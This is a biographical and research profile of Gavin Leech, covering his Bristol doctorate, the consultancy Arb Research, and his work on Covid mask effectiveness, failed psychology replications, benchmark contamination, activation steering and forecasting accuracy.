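# Gavin Leech: career, research and reviews of the AI alignment field

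## Career, training and present positions

Gavin Leech is a British researcher and writer who works on artificial intelligence, forecasting and the methods of science. He earned a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Bristol and in 2021 co-founded Arb Research, a consultancy that does research for clients. People in AI safety read him mostly for a yearly review, begun in 2023, of who is working on what in their field. Much of that field concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Leech also writes on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI where many alignment researchers post their work, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Users of both forums value forecasting and admire superforecasters, people whose past predictions rank among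 the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In his CV, Leech rates himself "above superforecaster level".

The CV is also the only source for most of the dates in his early career.

### Before Bristol

Leech studied economics and philosophy at the University of Aberdeen from 2008 to 2012. In 2014 he worked as an assistant statistician for the Scottish Government, and then built an operations database for STAND International, a non-governmental organisation. In 2015 and 2016 he held three short programming jobs, working on software for pharmacies, accommodation booking and procurement. He had no background in web development when he started the first. A few years later, in a profile for other effective altruists, he offered to talk to people about "How to get technical after an Arts degree".

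The longest of these jobs was at the insurer AXA, where he worked as a data scientist from 2016 to 2019. He led a team of five and built dozens of statistical models for pricing, medical risk and image recognition. From 2015 to 2019 he also took a second bachelor's degree, in mathematics and statistics, at the Open University, which teaches mainly by distance learning.

Leech first did AI safety research in 2018 at the first AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out a research project. His team of four worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward that the behaviour serves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the reward and a program learns by trial and error to earn it. The team built small simulated grid worlds to find where inferring the reward fails. Leech reports on the *PhD* page of his website that a team at DeepMind later reused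 the work. He stayed on with the camp until 2022, reviewing applicants.

### The Bristol doctorate

Leech left AXA in the summer of 2019 and spent a few months reading and going to workshops. In a diary of his doctorate, he counts 84 people he met that summer, 12 of whom he later worked with, and says he learned more in that time than in any three months of graduate school.

In September he joined the first intake of Bristol's Centre for Doctoral Training in Interactive Artificial Intelligence. British centres of this type admit students in yearly cohorts and teach them together for a year before they start individual research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, funds the centre. University of Bristol's *PhD positions in Interactive AI CDT*, a recruitment notice, gives the aim as training leaders in "human-in-the-loop and interpretable AI systems", meaning systems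 that keep a person involved and whose workings a person can follow. University of Bristol's *2019 Cohort* supports Leech's own account of his membership by including him in a list of six students. The diary records ten students at the start and four who dropped out, which would fit that list.

Leech had a low opinion of the taught year. By his account, half the programme covered "knowledge-driven" methods, in which people write rules and facts into a system by hand, and it included a compulsory course on entrepreneurship but none on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks such as today's language models. In January 2020 he met Laurence Aitchison, the machine learning researcher who became his supervisor.

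Leech's original project was in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst starts with a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity and narrows it as data come in. In many realistic models nobody can compute the exact answer, so analysts approximate it. Variational inference methods are fast but understate how uncertain the answer is. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods get the uncertainty about right but are far too slow on large models. Leech thought understated uncertainty mattered for policy, because a government with a falsely precise estimate may take a large step it cannot undo. He planned a programming language that would speed up any such method by using operations on large arrays to process many samples at once. He built a prototype, and a colleague, Thomas Heap, finished the language.

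By then Leech had turned to other research because of Covid-19. In April 2020 a collaborator asked him to help write up a model of the epidemic. He declined because he knew no epidemiology, but agreed when asked again. Within a year the group had seven papers. His thesis ended up covering epidemiology, psychology and machine learning, with flawed research methods as the common theme.

Leech and a friend decided to start a company, Arb, in July 2021, while he was still working on his doctorate. That autumn he got an internship at Ought, an AI research organisation, but worked on Arb instead. Around the same time he applied unsuccessfully to DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and for a Future of Life Institute fellowship. On his PhD page he mentions "a year off in which I started Arb", but according to the diary he founded Arb before the year off, which was 2022. He spent most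 of that year abroad getting the company going.

Leech began writing his thesis in April 2024 and submitted it in June. In *Methods Failing the Data, Data Failing the Methods* (2024), he says the whole doctorate took about 3,500 hours, 226 of them spent writing. The total is roughly two years of full-time work, spread over almost five years.

Leech enrolled in his PhD at Bristol in 2019. His PhD page dates the degree from 2019 to 2024, while his CV has 2020 to 2024. However, Bristol lists him in its 2019 cohort, and the CV itself includes a doctoral studentship from that year. Perhaps the CV leaves out the taught year, though Leech doesn't say so anywhere.

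Leech began his doctorate wanting to work on AI safety but ended up working on what he calls a "grab-bag" of other subjects, with "some safety work in there if you squint". He grants that the doctorate looks like a success by the usual measures, including first-author papers, top conferences and an academic job offer. But he had meant to become a great scientist, and "obviously this did not happen". He did learn to read and write papers properly and lost his awe of academia, and he concludes that the doctorate was probably worth it.

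In a longer essay, Leech draws on the experience to make a general case against doctorates. He argues that a doctorate is a poor way to pick the people whose judgement a society relies on, because it mostly tests patience and no part of it tests whether a candidate's beliefs are accurate. Borrowing a point from another writer, he adds that a failed project is a smaller risk for a supervisor, who has a portfolio of students, than for the student, who has only that project. He also cites research by Keloharju, which finds that doctoral students have worse mental health than similar people outside graduate school and attributes at least 80% of the gap to time in the programme itself.

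The essay ends with a short list of people who should go ahead anyway: those obsessed with their topic, very calm people who want to run a laboratory, and "rogues" who treat the stipend as a basic income while they build something else. Leech is plainly one of the rogues. The essay's evidence is uneven. The mental health finding comes from a proper comparison, but the dropout figure (half of his peers, against a British average he gives as 28%) comes from one small cohort in a centre's first year. He also puts it at four in ten in his diary.

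### Prague, a summer camp and an emergency team

Leech has held several part-time posts alongside his work at Arb. Since 2022 he has been an associate of Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), a research group at Charles University in Prague, where he has worked on communications and on formal theories of neglected problems with AI and other systems.

He teaches mostly at the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a camp for gifted students. His CV lists him as head of camp from 2021, but according to his diary, which is more exact, he first taught in August 2021, at an online version, and first led the camp a year later. He hires the staff, sets the curriculum and teaches classes on subjects such as research skills and cosmology. He also sits on the board of FABRIC, the camp's parent organisation.

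In 2022 and 2023 Leech was interim director of ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is among the most important moral aims, and ALERT was an attempt to set up a team for emergencies large enough to threaten that future. His job was to get the project started and run the search for an executive.

Two advisory jobs overlapped with this. He led a study of AI economics and immigration and briefed the UK Cabinet Office for the Mercatus Center, a US research centre. In 2023 and 2024 he assessed fellowship applications for the Future of Life Institute, which had turned him down for a fellowship in 2021.

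### The Dwarkesh Podcast and *The Scaling Era*

Leech reached his widest audience as head of research at the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 and 2025. On the podcast, Dwarkesh Patel conducts long interviews with heads of AI companies, researchers and scholars. Leech says he led the writing of the podcast's book and then became executive producer, researching guests, hiring, and managing five editors.

Stripe Press published the book, *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, in 2025, first digitally and then in print that October. "Scaling" refers to the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers give them more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The book sorts excerpts from Patel's interviews by theme into eight chapters, from scaling itself to safety and timelines. In *AMA*, Patel gives the example of Anthropic's chief executive,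 Dario Amodei, discussing why scaling works, followed on the next page by Demis Hassabis discussing DeepMind's plans.

Sources describe Leech's role in *The Scaling Era* differently. Arena's review, *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, treats him as co-writer, Core Memory, a podcast that interviewed Patel, calls him the co-author, and the bookseller NewSouth Books lists him as editor. These titles differ less than they seem to, because most of the text is transcript. The parts left to write were the primer, the opening of each chapter and the definitions in the margins, and none of these sources describes how Patel and Leech divided that work.

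Stripe Press advertises the book as the first comprehensive portrait of the technology. Reviewers liked it but did not accept "comprehensive". The longest review, *Between Hype and History* (American Affairs, 2026), concludes that the book preserves a primary source from a founding moment, and that the disagreements among its speakers count against reading it as hype. It also criticizes the narrow cast, which it describes as "a community talking to itself." The book leaves out Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, and Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will hit limits. The review also finds almost nothing in the book for policymakers. Arena praised the book's honesty about uncertainty but found its refusal to draw conclusions frustrating at times. It also noted that the material stops in November 2024, a long time ago in this field.

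Ordinary readers rated *The Scaling Era* fairly well on Goodreads, where 229 of 303 ratings were four or five stars. The most specific complaint there came from Mindaugas Mozūras, who accused the book of inflating a statistic. The book says language models complete 50% of code characters at Google, whereas Google's paper mentioned engineers accepting 37% of suggestions. Leech replied on the same page that the original sentence is unclear but that the graph supports his reading. The wording Mozūras quotes also seems to support Leech, because engineers accept 37% of the model's suggestions and those accepted suggestions make up half the characters.

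Leech said of the book that nobody sane would print a book about AI while the subject changes daily, but that he still thinks it is the best introduction available. He called the words "oral history" in the title a "protective amulet".

### gleech.org

Leech has blogged since 2010. His blog, *argmin gravitas*, is at gleech.org and holds more than 140 posts. He lists its subjects as AI and alignment, epistemology, philosophy, the methods of science, forecasting, books and travel. The book reviews alone total about a million words. He scores posts for his confidence in their claims and, from 1 to 10, for the importance of their topics, and he asks people who quote him to weight the posts accordingly. Some of the material dates from his teens, and he warns that he probably no longer agrees with all of it.

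The essay on doctorates mixes quotations, statistics, confession and advice, as is typical of the site. *A Life Really Worth Living*, from July 2026, is written as a class for talented young people, whom Leech warns against "other people's definitions of success". The AI posts are more argumentative. One from November 2025, *The jailbreak argument against LLM values*, appears on RSS Parrot's *argmin gravitas*, an automated relay of the blog. It opens with the claim that current language models have already solved the problem of giving an AI a chosen value, and the title indicates that Leech argues against this. In September 2026 he added a timeline of abilities that language models have gained since 2018.

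### Positions in 2026

As of July 2026 Leech was still running Arb, his main post, and was still an associate of ACS and head of camp at ESPR. He was also a fellow of the Cosmos Institute, which works on AI and philosophy, and a regrantor at Manifund, a charitable funding platform where regrantors choose which projects receive donors' money. The Cosmos fellowship dates from 2025, as does one from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on new technologies. Foresight Institute's *Gavin Leech* confirms his role at Arb, his Bristol doctorate and a 2024 fellowship at the International Strategy Forum.

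## Research papers on Covid-19, failed replications and language models

Leech opens his thesis by claiming that fields work very differently but fail in similar ways. He mostly drops this claim by the end, concluding that the only problem epidemiology, psychology and machine learning share is underreporting, where researchers leave out results or details of what they tried. He calls this the "*ur*-problem" because it hides all the others. The thesis consists of separate studies that differ a lot in design and in how much of the work was his.

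### Mask wearing and Covid-19

Leech worked on four Covid papers. The first, published in *Science* in 2020, estimated the effects of government measures against the virus, and he wrote most of its first draft. The second tested how much such estimates depend on the model's assumptions. The third estimated that transmission in Europe falls by 42% from the peak of winter to the peak of summer.

He led the writing of the fourth, on masks, and shares first authorship with Charlie Rogers-Smith. *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Leech, Rogers-Smith et al., 2022) starts from a flaw in earlier research that Leech takes credit for identifying. Many studies had no good data on who wore masks, so they looked for a drop in transmission after the date a government made masks compulsory. That works only if people start wearing masks when the mandate begins, and mostly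 they didn't. In South Korea, voluntary wearing had already levelled off at 94% before the mandate. In the Netherlands and Switzerland, where the mandates covered only public transport, few people reported wearing masks most of the time even three weeks after the mandates began. On average, wearing rose by only 8.6% after a new national mandate.

The team replaced the dates with data from a survey by the University of Maryland and Facebook, which asked a random sample of Facebook users whether they had worn a mask in public most or all of the time over the past week. The survey received about 20 million responses. A separate survey covered the United States. Together they gave daily figures for 92 regions (55 countries and 37 US states) from May to September 2020.

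The model estimates the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. For each region and day, the model multiplies five terms:

$$R = R_{\text{init}} \times X \times W \times M \times e^{z}$$

Here $R_{\text{init}}$ is the region's starting value, $X$ the effect of government measures, $W$ the effect of masks, $M$ the effect of people's movement (measured from phone data), and $z$ a weekly random drift that accounts for everything else. The mask term is $W = e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the share of people who report wearing masks and $\alpha$ is the unknown strength of the effect. The model converts *R* into daily infections, adjusts for the delay before cases appear in official counts, and estimates which values of $\alpha$ fit the reported cases. The starting assumption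 is that masks are equally likely to help or harm.

The paper estimates that going from no masks to everyone reporting that they wear one cuts *R* by 25%, with an interval from 6% to 43%. In a region with 1,000 infections, no masks and an *R* of 1.2, there would be roughly 6,200 new infections per round after ten rounds of transmission, or about 50 days. With everyone masked, *R* would fall to 0.9 and there would be about 350. At the bottom of the interval, however, *R* would still be 1.13, and the epidemic would grow to about 3,300 infections per round. At the top, *R* would be 0.68 and there would be only about 20. The paper therefore provides fairly strong evidence that masks help, but much weaker evidence that they could make a growing epidemic shrink.

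No region reached 100% mask-wearing, and the levels people reported cut transmission by 19% on average. For comparison, Leech and colleagues estimated that all government measures in the first wave together cut transmission by about 80%.

The authors reran the model under 60 variations, and 95% of the central estimates fell between 22.7% and 31.3%. They also replaced the survey figures with a straight line between each region's first and last values, to test whether the general trend of rising mask wearing and falling transmission could produce the result by itself. The straight lines gave a small and very uncertain effect of 7.6%. The study is observational, as the authors stress, so something else that changed along with mask wearing could account for part of the effect. People also exaggerate how often they wear masks, which would make the true effect of universal wearing larger than 25%.

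When the same team used mandate dates in the model instead of survey data, they found no effect of mandates on transmission. They take this to mean that such an effect is hard to detect, not that it is absent.

### The dispute with Mike Harris

The most detailed criticism came from Mike Harris, a reader who reran the model from the published code for *We Still Don't Know If Masks Work*. He first ruled out a common suspicion, that the authors had picked the summer of 2020 to make masks look good, because the estimated effect rose to 40% when he extended the data to December.

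Harris's main objection concerned differences between regions. In the fitted model, regions with more mask wearing also had higher starting values of *R*, which cancelled out most of the benefit. The evidence for masks therefore came from changes over time within each region. Harris suggested that people may wear more masks where the virus spreads easily, in which case masks could still work, or that a wave of infections may lead people to put on masks while also leaving many of them immune, so that transmission would have fallen anyway. When he made every region share one starting value, the estimated effect of masks was −10%, meaning they were slightly harmful. Holding each region's mask wearing constant at its average gave an estimated benefit of about 8%, which was not statistically significant.

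In *we have some evidence that masks work*, Leech and Rogers-Smith replied that neither variation tests what Harris wanted to test. If two regions have different starting values but the model treats them as equal, the mask term has to make up the difference. Since the regions with higher values wore more masks, the model can fit the data only if masks spread the virus. Holding mask-wearing constant, they said, fits the model to false data. They proposed setting wearing to zero at the start of the period, so that only later changes count, and got a 40% reduction with a wide margin of error. They also didn't accept the result from Harris's longer window as support, because many governments switched to regional rules after September and the data no longer suited a national model.

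The reply deals well with the two variations but less well with immunity. The 40% figure still depends on the changes within regions that Harris distrusted. The researchers' best answer is that mask wearing and new cases were almost uncorrelated in their data (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match), which limits how far outbreaks could have driven people to mask up. Harris's second post, *the effectiveness of masks is limited*, pointed out that the model ignores past infections, though he had no evidence that including them would change the estimate. He also calculated that changes in mask wearing explained only 2% of the weekly variation in growth rates.

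The two sides bet $100, payable to the charity evaluator GiveWell, on a large randomised trial then under way in Bangladesh. Leech bet that it would imply a reduction of more than 15% if everyone wore masks. Harris conceded after the trial came out. Its results, scaled up to universal mask-wearing, implied a reduction of about 15% for cloth masks and 28% for surgical ones.

This is weaker support for the paper than it sounds. Leech had first proposed betting on *R*, but the trial did not measure *R*, so the bet was on total cases instead. Harris later argued that the difference matters because a cut in *R* compounds with every round of infection. He estimated that the paper's figures imply half as many infections in the trial villages after three months, whereas the trial found 5–10% fewer. Infections from other villages could explain some of that gap. Still, the gap is probably the best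 argument that 25% is too high.

Other evidence suggests that masks help, though how much is uncertain. *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a systematic review, found two randomised trials in community settings. The Bangladesh trial showed a 9.5% reduction in symptomatic infections, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero effect. The other found infections in 1.8% of people advised to wear masks and 2.1% of the rest, a difference too small to be conclusive. In a later review, *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2*, 31 of 34 community studies had results favouring masks. Cochrane's reviewers were more sceptical, calling it uncertain whether masks slow the spread of respiratory viruses at all. Scientific American criticised this conclusion as confusing and as a product of Cochrane's approach.

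### Failed replications in psychology

The psychology part of the thesis grew out of a blog post in which Leech collected famous findings that later studies failed to reproduce, which he called "reversals". They included the claim that arranging your face into a smile makes you happier, and ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Psychologists usually report such effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. *Replications and Reversals in the Social Sciences* (Hartmann, Alzahawi and colleagues, 2021) reports a smiling effect of 0.43 in the original study and about 0.03 in replications. Leech advised dividing any surprising new effect by somewhere between 2 and 100 until better evidence arrives.

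The post got a much bigger response than he expected, and in *Reversals in psychology* he encouraged readers to check the list and report any reversals that had themselves been reversed. FORRT, an open science organisation, took over the list as a crowdsourced project. The original list had 53 effects according to the thesis and 49 according to a FORRT document. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications* confirms that the project was based on Leech's collection and had about 150 entries in 2021. By the time of the thesis, volunteers had built a dataset of about 1,930 replication studies, with the original and repeated effect sizes side by side. Two people entered each record independently, which kept errors below 1%.

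On average, effects were 0.34 standard deviations smaller in the replication than in the original study. If an original study reported an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the average person in the treated group scored higher than 69% of the untreated group. A drop of 0.34 reduces that to 56%, where 50% would mean no effect. In many cases, the effect changed direction.

But the sample is not random. Leech began by looking for failures, and the early contributors concentrated on famous studies, so the collection would show large shrinkage even if most of psychology were sound. Leech acknowledges this in his thesis and offers 0.34 only as a description of the dataset. Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Tracking and mainstreaming replications in the social, cognitive, and behavioral sciences* and decline to give any summary figures for psychology or its subfields. They do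 cite two large replication projects in which effects averaged about half their original size, and those are a better guide to the field as a whole.

The database is more useful for looking up a particular finding. In February 2025 it covered 1,118 original articles and had a tool that checks a reading list for studies that others have tried to replicate. Leech started the project alone, helped organise the volunteers, designed analyses and wrote the first draft of the paper. He contributed much less to a related article, *The Replication Database* (Röseler and Leech, 2024), which describes 1,239 pairs of original and repeated findings. It has more than 95 other co-authors, and Leech logs ten hours of work on it.

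### Misleading evaluations in machine learning

*Questionable practices in machine learning* (2024), on which Leech was lead writer, is about how a model's reported score can mislead. According to the thesis, there are "at least 43 ways" this can happen. Leech says that staff at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, have used the work and that at least one industrial lab has made it part of an evaluation checklist.

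To illustrate underreporting, suppose a team trains ten versions of a model that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each measured score by about two points. The best of the ten will score around 73% on average. If the team publishes only that score, it reports a three-point improvement that is due to chance.

Later work adds two examples. The first is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and the model can recall answers instead of working them out. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave up on a coding test it had published in 2024, partly because of contamination, and recommended another. The second is "benchmaxxing". Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, which reproduces project notes from Leech's consultancy, uses the word for memorising a test, training on paraphrases of it, or tuning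 a model for one narrow task. These practices raise the score but give little benefit to a user with a slightly different task.

### Activation addition

Leech also co-wrote *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on steering language models that is not among the nine papers he lists in his thesis. It describes a way to change a model's behaviour without training it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The method runs two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second set from the first. It multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the same layer while the model handles a new prompt. This shifts the output towards the first prompt. The method worked best at the middle layers.

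Later researchers kept the idea but changed how they compute the difference. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) averages activations over a set of example texts and subtracts the average for ordinary training text, so the result depends less on the wording of a single pair of prompts. The literature was sizeable by 2026. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites work that uses steering to improve instruction-following, control several behaviours at once and avoid side effects.

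### Semantic duplicates and benchmark scores

The most recent of these papers, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), returns to contamination. AI developers try to remove test questions from their training data, mostly by searching for matching strings of text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues look for semantic duplicates, which such a search misses because they match a test question in meaning but not in wording. For instance, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with different variable names and a different method.

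Leech came up with the research question, helped design the experiments, raised the money and wrote the abstract and limitations section. He logs about 100 hours on the paper, which he lists under an alternative title, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*. The team asked for $47,000 on Manifund for the first stage, in which he and his co-supervisor, Nandi Schoots, would work unpaid.

The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the text from the model's main training phase and all of the data from the later phases, about 260 gigabytes in total. Arb's announcement overstated this by saying that they had searched the entire training corpus. A separate model converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers selected the texts closest in meaning to each test question. Google's Gemini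 models then judged which of these were real duplicates.

They searched for questions from four tests. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the questions from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They found none for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. At least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the training data word for word, which the Olmo team has since fixed. Standard filters, even when combined, removed only 10.87% of the semantic duplicates for CodeForces and 0.57% of those for MBPP.

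The paper describes its figures as lower bounds because the search covered only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches would push the figures up. With 100 candidates per question, a judge that wrongly accepted 1.5% of them would find a false match for about 78% of questions. In a hand-labelled sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first judge flagged, which should have removed many of these errors. A safer figure for CodeForces may be 28.4%, the share of questions whose closest match was a duplicate.

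The researchers next tested whether duplicates raise scores. They split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half (the "seen" questions), and tested it on both halves and on a related test. They created the semantic duplicates artificially and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, supply worked answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where there were several kinds of semantic duplicate, it shows the kind that gave the best score on seen questions.

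| Test | Before | Exact duplicates (seen / unseen) | Semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Related test (before / after semantic duplicates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 / 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

The paper calls the pattern in the first row shallow generalization: the model improves on the whole test, including questions it saw no duplicates of, but not on a similar test. Training on texts that were merely close in topic gave no such gain. However, only MuSR shows the full pattern for semantic duplicates. On ZebraLogic they barely helped, and one kind lowered the score. On MBPP, scores on the related test rose more than scores on MBPP itself, which looks like the broader kind of learning that the paper describes as mostly missing. The MuSR result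 is also open to doubt, because Olmo 3 scores close to random guessing on the related test, which may be too hard to show an improvement.

A further experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. The authors estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP question. They mixed duplicates of MuSR questions into ordinary training data at that rate, and trained three models with and without them. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unseen questions. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse between the fifth pass and the tenth. Compared with that model's score at the fifth pass, the advantage is only about 5 points. The results for the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are cleaner. The rate is debatable, because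 the authors estimated it from MBPP, which has many natural duplicates, and applied it to MuSR, which has none.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest commercial models, because their training data is secret. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, find that semantic duplicates act more like exact ones as models become more capable, which would make the problem worse. But *The Contamination Paradox* cites research in which leaked test questions made little or no difference to models trained on very large amounts of data, as leading models are.

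Spiesberger and colleagues claim that duplicates account for some of the gains on these tests, but they warn against reading the paper as a debunking of AI progress. They also address the objection that shallow generalization may not matter, since a model can still be useful if developers can cover every common task in training. They accept this in part, but want developers to say so when they report scores. In the longer term, Arb plans to split benchmark gains into four parts: benchmaxxing, deliberate training in narrow skills, sophisticated pattern-matching to training data, and general methods that solve a whole class of problems. The paper gives evidence of pattern-matching on a few tests but does not yet estimate its share of overall progress.

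## Arb Research and its studies of forecasting

Clients pay for most of Arb's work, though it lists its paper on semantic duplicates as pro bono. They usually want a research question answered quickly, with a review of the evidence, a dataset or a forecast. Arb also offers "jaundiced literature reviews" on its forum profile. Leech co-founded Arb with Misha Yagudin, according to EA Forum's *Arb*. Yagudin became known through his work with Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an exceptional tournament record. In an early recruitment notice, Arb said its first six months of work had included vaccine strategy, AI risk, economics, grantmaking and large-scale data collection, and that it only took on projects it thought important.

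Arb's clients are mostly funders and policy organisations. Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research*, a copy of the firm's home page from March 2026, lists eight, including Stripe, the Institute for Progress, the AI safety organisation FAR AI, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Past projects include scouting locations for clinical trials and reviewing the economics of elite education.

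It is less clear who runs Arb now. Leech and Yagudin were still the directors in January 2024, according to an Arb report, but the March 2026 home page names Leech and Charles Dillon. Yagudin was still involved in 2025, as he is second on Arb's list of contributors for that year, which includes no one named Charles. Judging from the home page and the list, Dillon probably became co-lead around the start of 2026. Neither gives Yagudin's current role.

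Arb is small. In its review of 2025, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it reported 37 projects and the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff. The average project therefore took less than seven weeks of one person's time. The review credits 27 people by first name, most of whom must have worked part-time or briefly.

Most of those projects were private. Outsiders can judge Arb only by its unpaid studies and those that clients let it publish, which may be better than the rest or just less sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how often clients acted on Arb's findings, or how often its advice turned out right. This is awkward for a firm that specialises in forecasting, because forecasters normally earn trust through public scores of their accuracy.

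### Forecasters against experts

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) examines a claim that admirers of superforecasters often make, that skilled generalists predict better than subject experts. Open Philanthropy paid Arb for the study, which took 2.1 person-weeks. Leech posted it under his username, technicalities, with Yagudin and Arb as co-authors.

Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public, though they called this almost trivial, since people who forecast as a hobby follow current affairs more closely than average. They were 95% confident that forecasters beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies on whether forecasters beat experts, and many of those were poor.

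In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Averaging many guesses cancels out individual errors, so a crowd of forecasters can beat a lone expert even if none of its members knows more than the expert. The other studies had too few experts to make a good average, or their experts had aims besides accuracy.

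In one study of intelligence analysts, the researchers asked readers to estimate the probabilities implied by the analysts' written reports. Mandel, a critic, pointed out that the better a reader was at forecasting, the more accurate the reports seemed when that reader interpreted them, with a correlation of 0.98. The analysts' apparent skill may therefore have depended mostly on who read their reports. The researchers published a response.

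The most famous evidence for forecasters is David Ignatius's report in the *Washington Post* in November 2013 that the top forecasters in a government project had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The project was a four-year tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, gave the title of superforecaster to the top 2% of its volunteers each year.

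People usually support the 30% figure with an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. Goldstein and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts on 139 geopolitical questions. Analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where participants bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. Good Judgment asked its volunteers for probabilities and combined them with an algorithm. Both sets were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The analysts' market scored about 0.23 and Good Judgment's best algorithm about 0.15, an improvement of 34.7%.

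That gap is real, but it is between the analysts' market and an algorithm that combined volunteers' forecasts. The algorithm took recent forecasts from selected volunteers, gave more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological profiles, and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. The researchers chose it afterwards as the most accurate method, although several others came within 2% of it. When Good Judgment's volunteers traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Leech and Yagudin concluded, with 85% confidence, that the algorithm accounted for part of the advantage.

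Leech and Yagudin at first wrongly described the volunteers as all superforecasters. A reader, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the algorithm drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin defended the original wording, citing a 2017 paper by members of the Good Judgment Project that described the result in the same way. Arb then wrote to Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and the company confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin then corrected the post.

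It is also doubtful whether the analysts count as experts. Another reader, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, noted that analysts specialise while the tournament covered many subjects, so someone who knew the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Leech agreed that the Goldstein study provides little evidence about experts either way, and said he only wanted to stop people from using it as strong evidence.

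Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, conceded in a long reply that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and that their own website had added to the confusion. They didn't know where Ignatius got his 30%, since fewer than a fifth of the questions in Goldstein's comparison had closed when his column came out. But they stood by the 34.7% as a measure of Good Judgment's best methods. As new evidence, they reported that the accuracy of the superforecasters' own prediction market, in the tournament's fourth year, did not differ significantly from the algorithm's.

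If a market of superforecasters is as good as the algorithm, and the algorithm beat the analysts' market, then superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts even in the same format, which was the comparison Arb said was missing. But the two results come from different years and different questions, and a study can find no significant difference when a moderate one exists. The results make an advantage for superforecasters plausible but don't measure it.

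Warren Hatch, also of Good Judgment, complained that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters, and said the best results come from combining them with experts. Leech and Yagudin had guessed, with 40% confidence, that expertise helps in complex fields like machine learning, so it might be better to forecast AI by recruiting machine learning researchers who are keen on forecasting than by relying on generalists. They also thought, with 33% confidence, that becoming a top forecaster might not be very hard for someone who knows the subject, gets basic training and forecasts regularly.

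A few weeks later Leech went back to another supposed source of the idea, Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The "dilettantes" in its main experiment were experts forecasting outside their precise area, though Leech had remembered the book as showing that top generalists match experts.

### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Tournament questions mostly close within months, so they provide little evidence about predictions made decades ahead. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was particularly interested in these long-range predictions. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply, which he took from the economist Tyler Cowen, was to ask how well past thinkers had predicted the future. In 2022 he commissioned Arb to find out, and he published his own interpretation of the results that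 June.

Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three" and looked up who they were: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files of their non-fiction books, essays and interviews, about a third of the total, and searched them for predictions with text patterns and by hand. Contractors helped to grade the hundreds of predictions it found. The work took about eight weeks.

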